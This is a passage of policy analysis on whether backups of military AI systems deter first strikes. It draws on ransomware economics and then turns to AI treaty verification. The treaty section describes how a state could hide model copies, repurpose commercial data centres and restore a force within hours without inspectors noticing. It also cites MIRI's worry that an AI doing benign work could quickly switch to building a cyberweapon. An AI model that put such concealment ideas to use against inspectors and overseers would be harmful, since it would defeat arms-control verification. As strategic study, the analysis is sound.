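Ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is a real case in which backups affect an attacker's incentives. Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *On the Economics of Ransomware*, built what they believed was the first game-theoretic model of the ransomware business. In their model, each organisation decides how much effort to put into backups, and the attacker decides how hard to attack and how much to demand.

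In the model, a victim pays only if the ransom is no higher than *L*/*b*, where *L* is the cost of losing its data permanently and *b* is its backup effort. If *L* is 5, raising backup effort from 1 to 5 lowers the most a victim will pay from 5 to 1. If backups are cheap enough, organisations make so many that ransoms no longer cover the attacker's expenses, and the attacker gives up. Backups then deter attacks by making them unprofitable, without any threat of retaliation.

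This deterrence can fail when backups cost somewhat more. Organisations would be better off as a group if all of them invested enough to drive the attacker away, but each saves money by investing less, and the attacks resume. This happens even when organisations give future losses their full weight, so short-sightedness is only part of the explanation. When attacks are very cheap, no realistic amount of backing up will deter them, although organisations can still reduce their losses by coordinating. Attackers may also switch targets, since in the model they concentrate on whichever group has more to lose.

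*Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (Galinkin, 2021) reaches a similar practical conclusion with a later model that uses data on real attacks. The model calculates an attacker's expected profit from the size of the payments, the chance of being paid and the cost of attacking. Galinkin finds that the most promising remedy is for organisations to keep off-site backups, with government incentives to do so. Private AI companies might need similar incentives. A company would pay for enough protection to cover its own losses, but probably not enough to cover its country's losses if its data centres failed during a war.

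The model of Laszka and colleagues also includes a loss from interrupted business, which the victim suffers whether or not it pays the ransom. In their main example this loss is 10, twice the cost of permanent data loss at a backup effort of 1, and extra backups do not reduce it. An extortionist earns nothing from the interruption, but a government at war might want only to cause it. They also point out that backups do not deter data theft, because a spy profits from copying the data whether or not the victim still has it.

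| What the attacker wants | What backups do to its reward |
|---|---|
| A ransom | Remove most of it |
| To destroy the model for good | Remove it, unless the attacker finds every copy |
| To stop the force for a few hours | Very little, unless restoring takes minutes |
| To reduce the size of the force for months | Nothing, if the attacker destroys processors |
| A copy for itself | Nothing, and extra copies make theft easier |

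### Is it still worth striking first?

Suppose A and B each have the force in the hardware example, with 12,500 running copies. A strikes first, stops all of B's copies and destroys 60 per cent of its processors without losing anything. A has then won the contest in software outright, unless B has a backup. With a backup, B is back to 5,000 copies in about two hours, and A is ahead by 2.5 to one.

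A backup therefore leaves A with a substantial lead instead of a total victory. Whether that lead is worth a war depends on what A can do with it. The backup would save B if A needed three times B's strength to win, but not if A needed only twice. Another 25,000 processors somewhere A did not attack would let B run 8,125 copies and cut A's lead to about 1.5 to one. Spare processors are expensive, but once B has a few safe backups, they discourage an attack more than any number of additional backups would.

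B may not need to match A. If 1,000 copies could do damage that A would find unacceptable, B would still have a second-strike force after losing 60 per cent of its processors, and would keep it until A had destroyed 92 per cent of them. B would also need working links to whatever it used to do the damage, and A would probably attack those too.

The two hours matter most if A can use them to make its advantage permanent. While B's force is down, A could attack the remaining data centres, the storage sites or the engineers who hold the keys. B could reduce this danger by always keeping some copies running on separate systems, but that would be more like keeping part of the force on alert than keeping a virtual arsenal.

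The claim that backups remove the reward for striking first holds for an attack on the software alone. It is much weaker for an attack on the hardware, and it fails if the attacker needs only a few hours to win.

### Would anyone see it coming?

Backups could also help a government break a treaty. Suppose two rivals agree to delete their military AI systems. Either could keep a copy on a few disks in a safe, and that copy would be even harder for inspectors to find than Schelling's plutonium at the bottom of a well. The violator could have thousands of copies running within two hours of deciding to restore the system. Its rival would have no useful warning unless it noticed and responded before then.

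A hidden backup is useless without processors, which are much harder to hide. If each draws about a kilowatt, 100,000 of them need 100 megawatts, not counting cooling. Inspectors might find a secret data centre of that size from its power lines and waste heat, though Wildeford and Delaney warn that a country could build underground or spread the work over many sites.

A violator may not need a secret data centre, however. It could use a commercial one that had been answering customers' questions the day before. The building would look the same from outside, and even inspectors inside would have to know what the processors were doing to detect the change. A warhead plant starting work would be easier to detect, because it needs deliveries of plutonium and its activity has few innocent explanations.

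Observers disagree about how well countries can monitor each other's AI projects. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. MIRI adds that an AI system doing acceptable work, such as writing software, might very quickly switch to making a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, AI systems doing research without human help would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. Developing a new system may take that long, but restoring an existing one would take hours.

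Limiting processors would give more warning than banning copies. If a treaty allowed each country 100,000 processors, neither could run more than 12,500 copies of this model, however many copies it had hidden. A violator that wanted to run more would need months to obtain the chips. Its rival would have no warning of the first 12,500 copies but a good chance of detecting a larger force in advance. The limit would have to cover civilian processors too, which would make it very expensive, and the countries would have to lower it whenever a better model could do the same work with fewer processors.

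A rival with its own hidden backup could respond just as quickly once it noticed. If both sides can restore their forces in two hours and B takes two days to notice what A has done, A has a monopoly for two days. That is very short by nuclear standards, but an AI system attacking computer networks might do great damage in that time. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared that governments would watch each other's AI projects with near paranoia, in what they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

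A cautious government might decide that it was safest never to switch its force off. If an AI system could be restored in two hours, shutting it down would give leaders hardly any time to change their minds, unlike dismantling warheads. It would also leave them exposed if their rival had only pretended to shut down its own.
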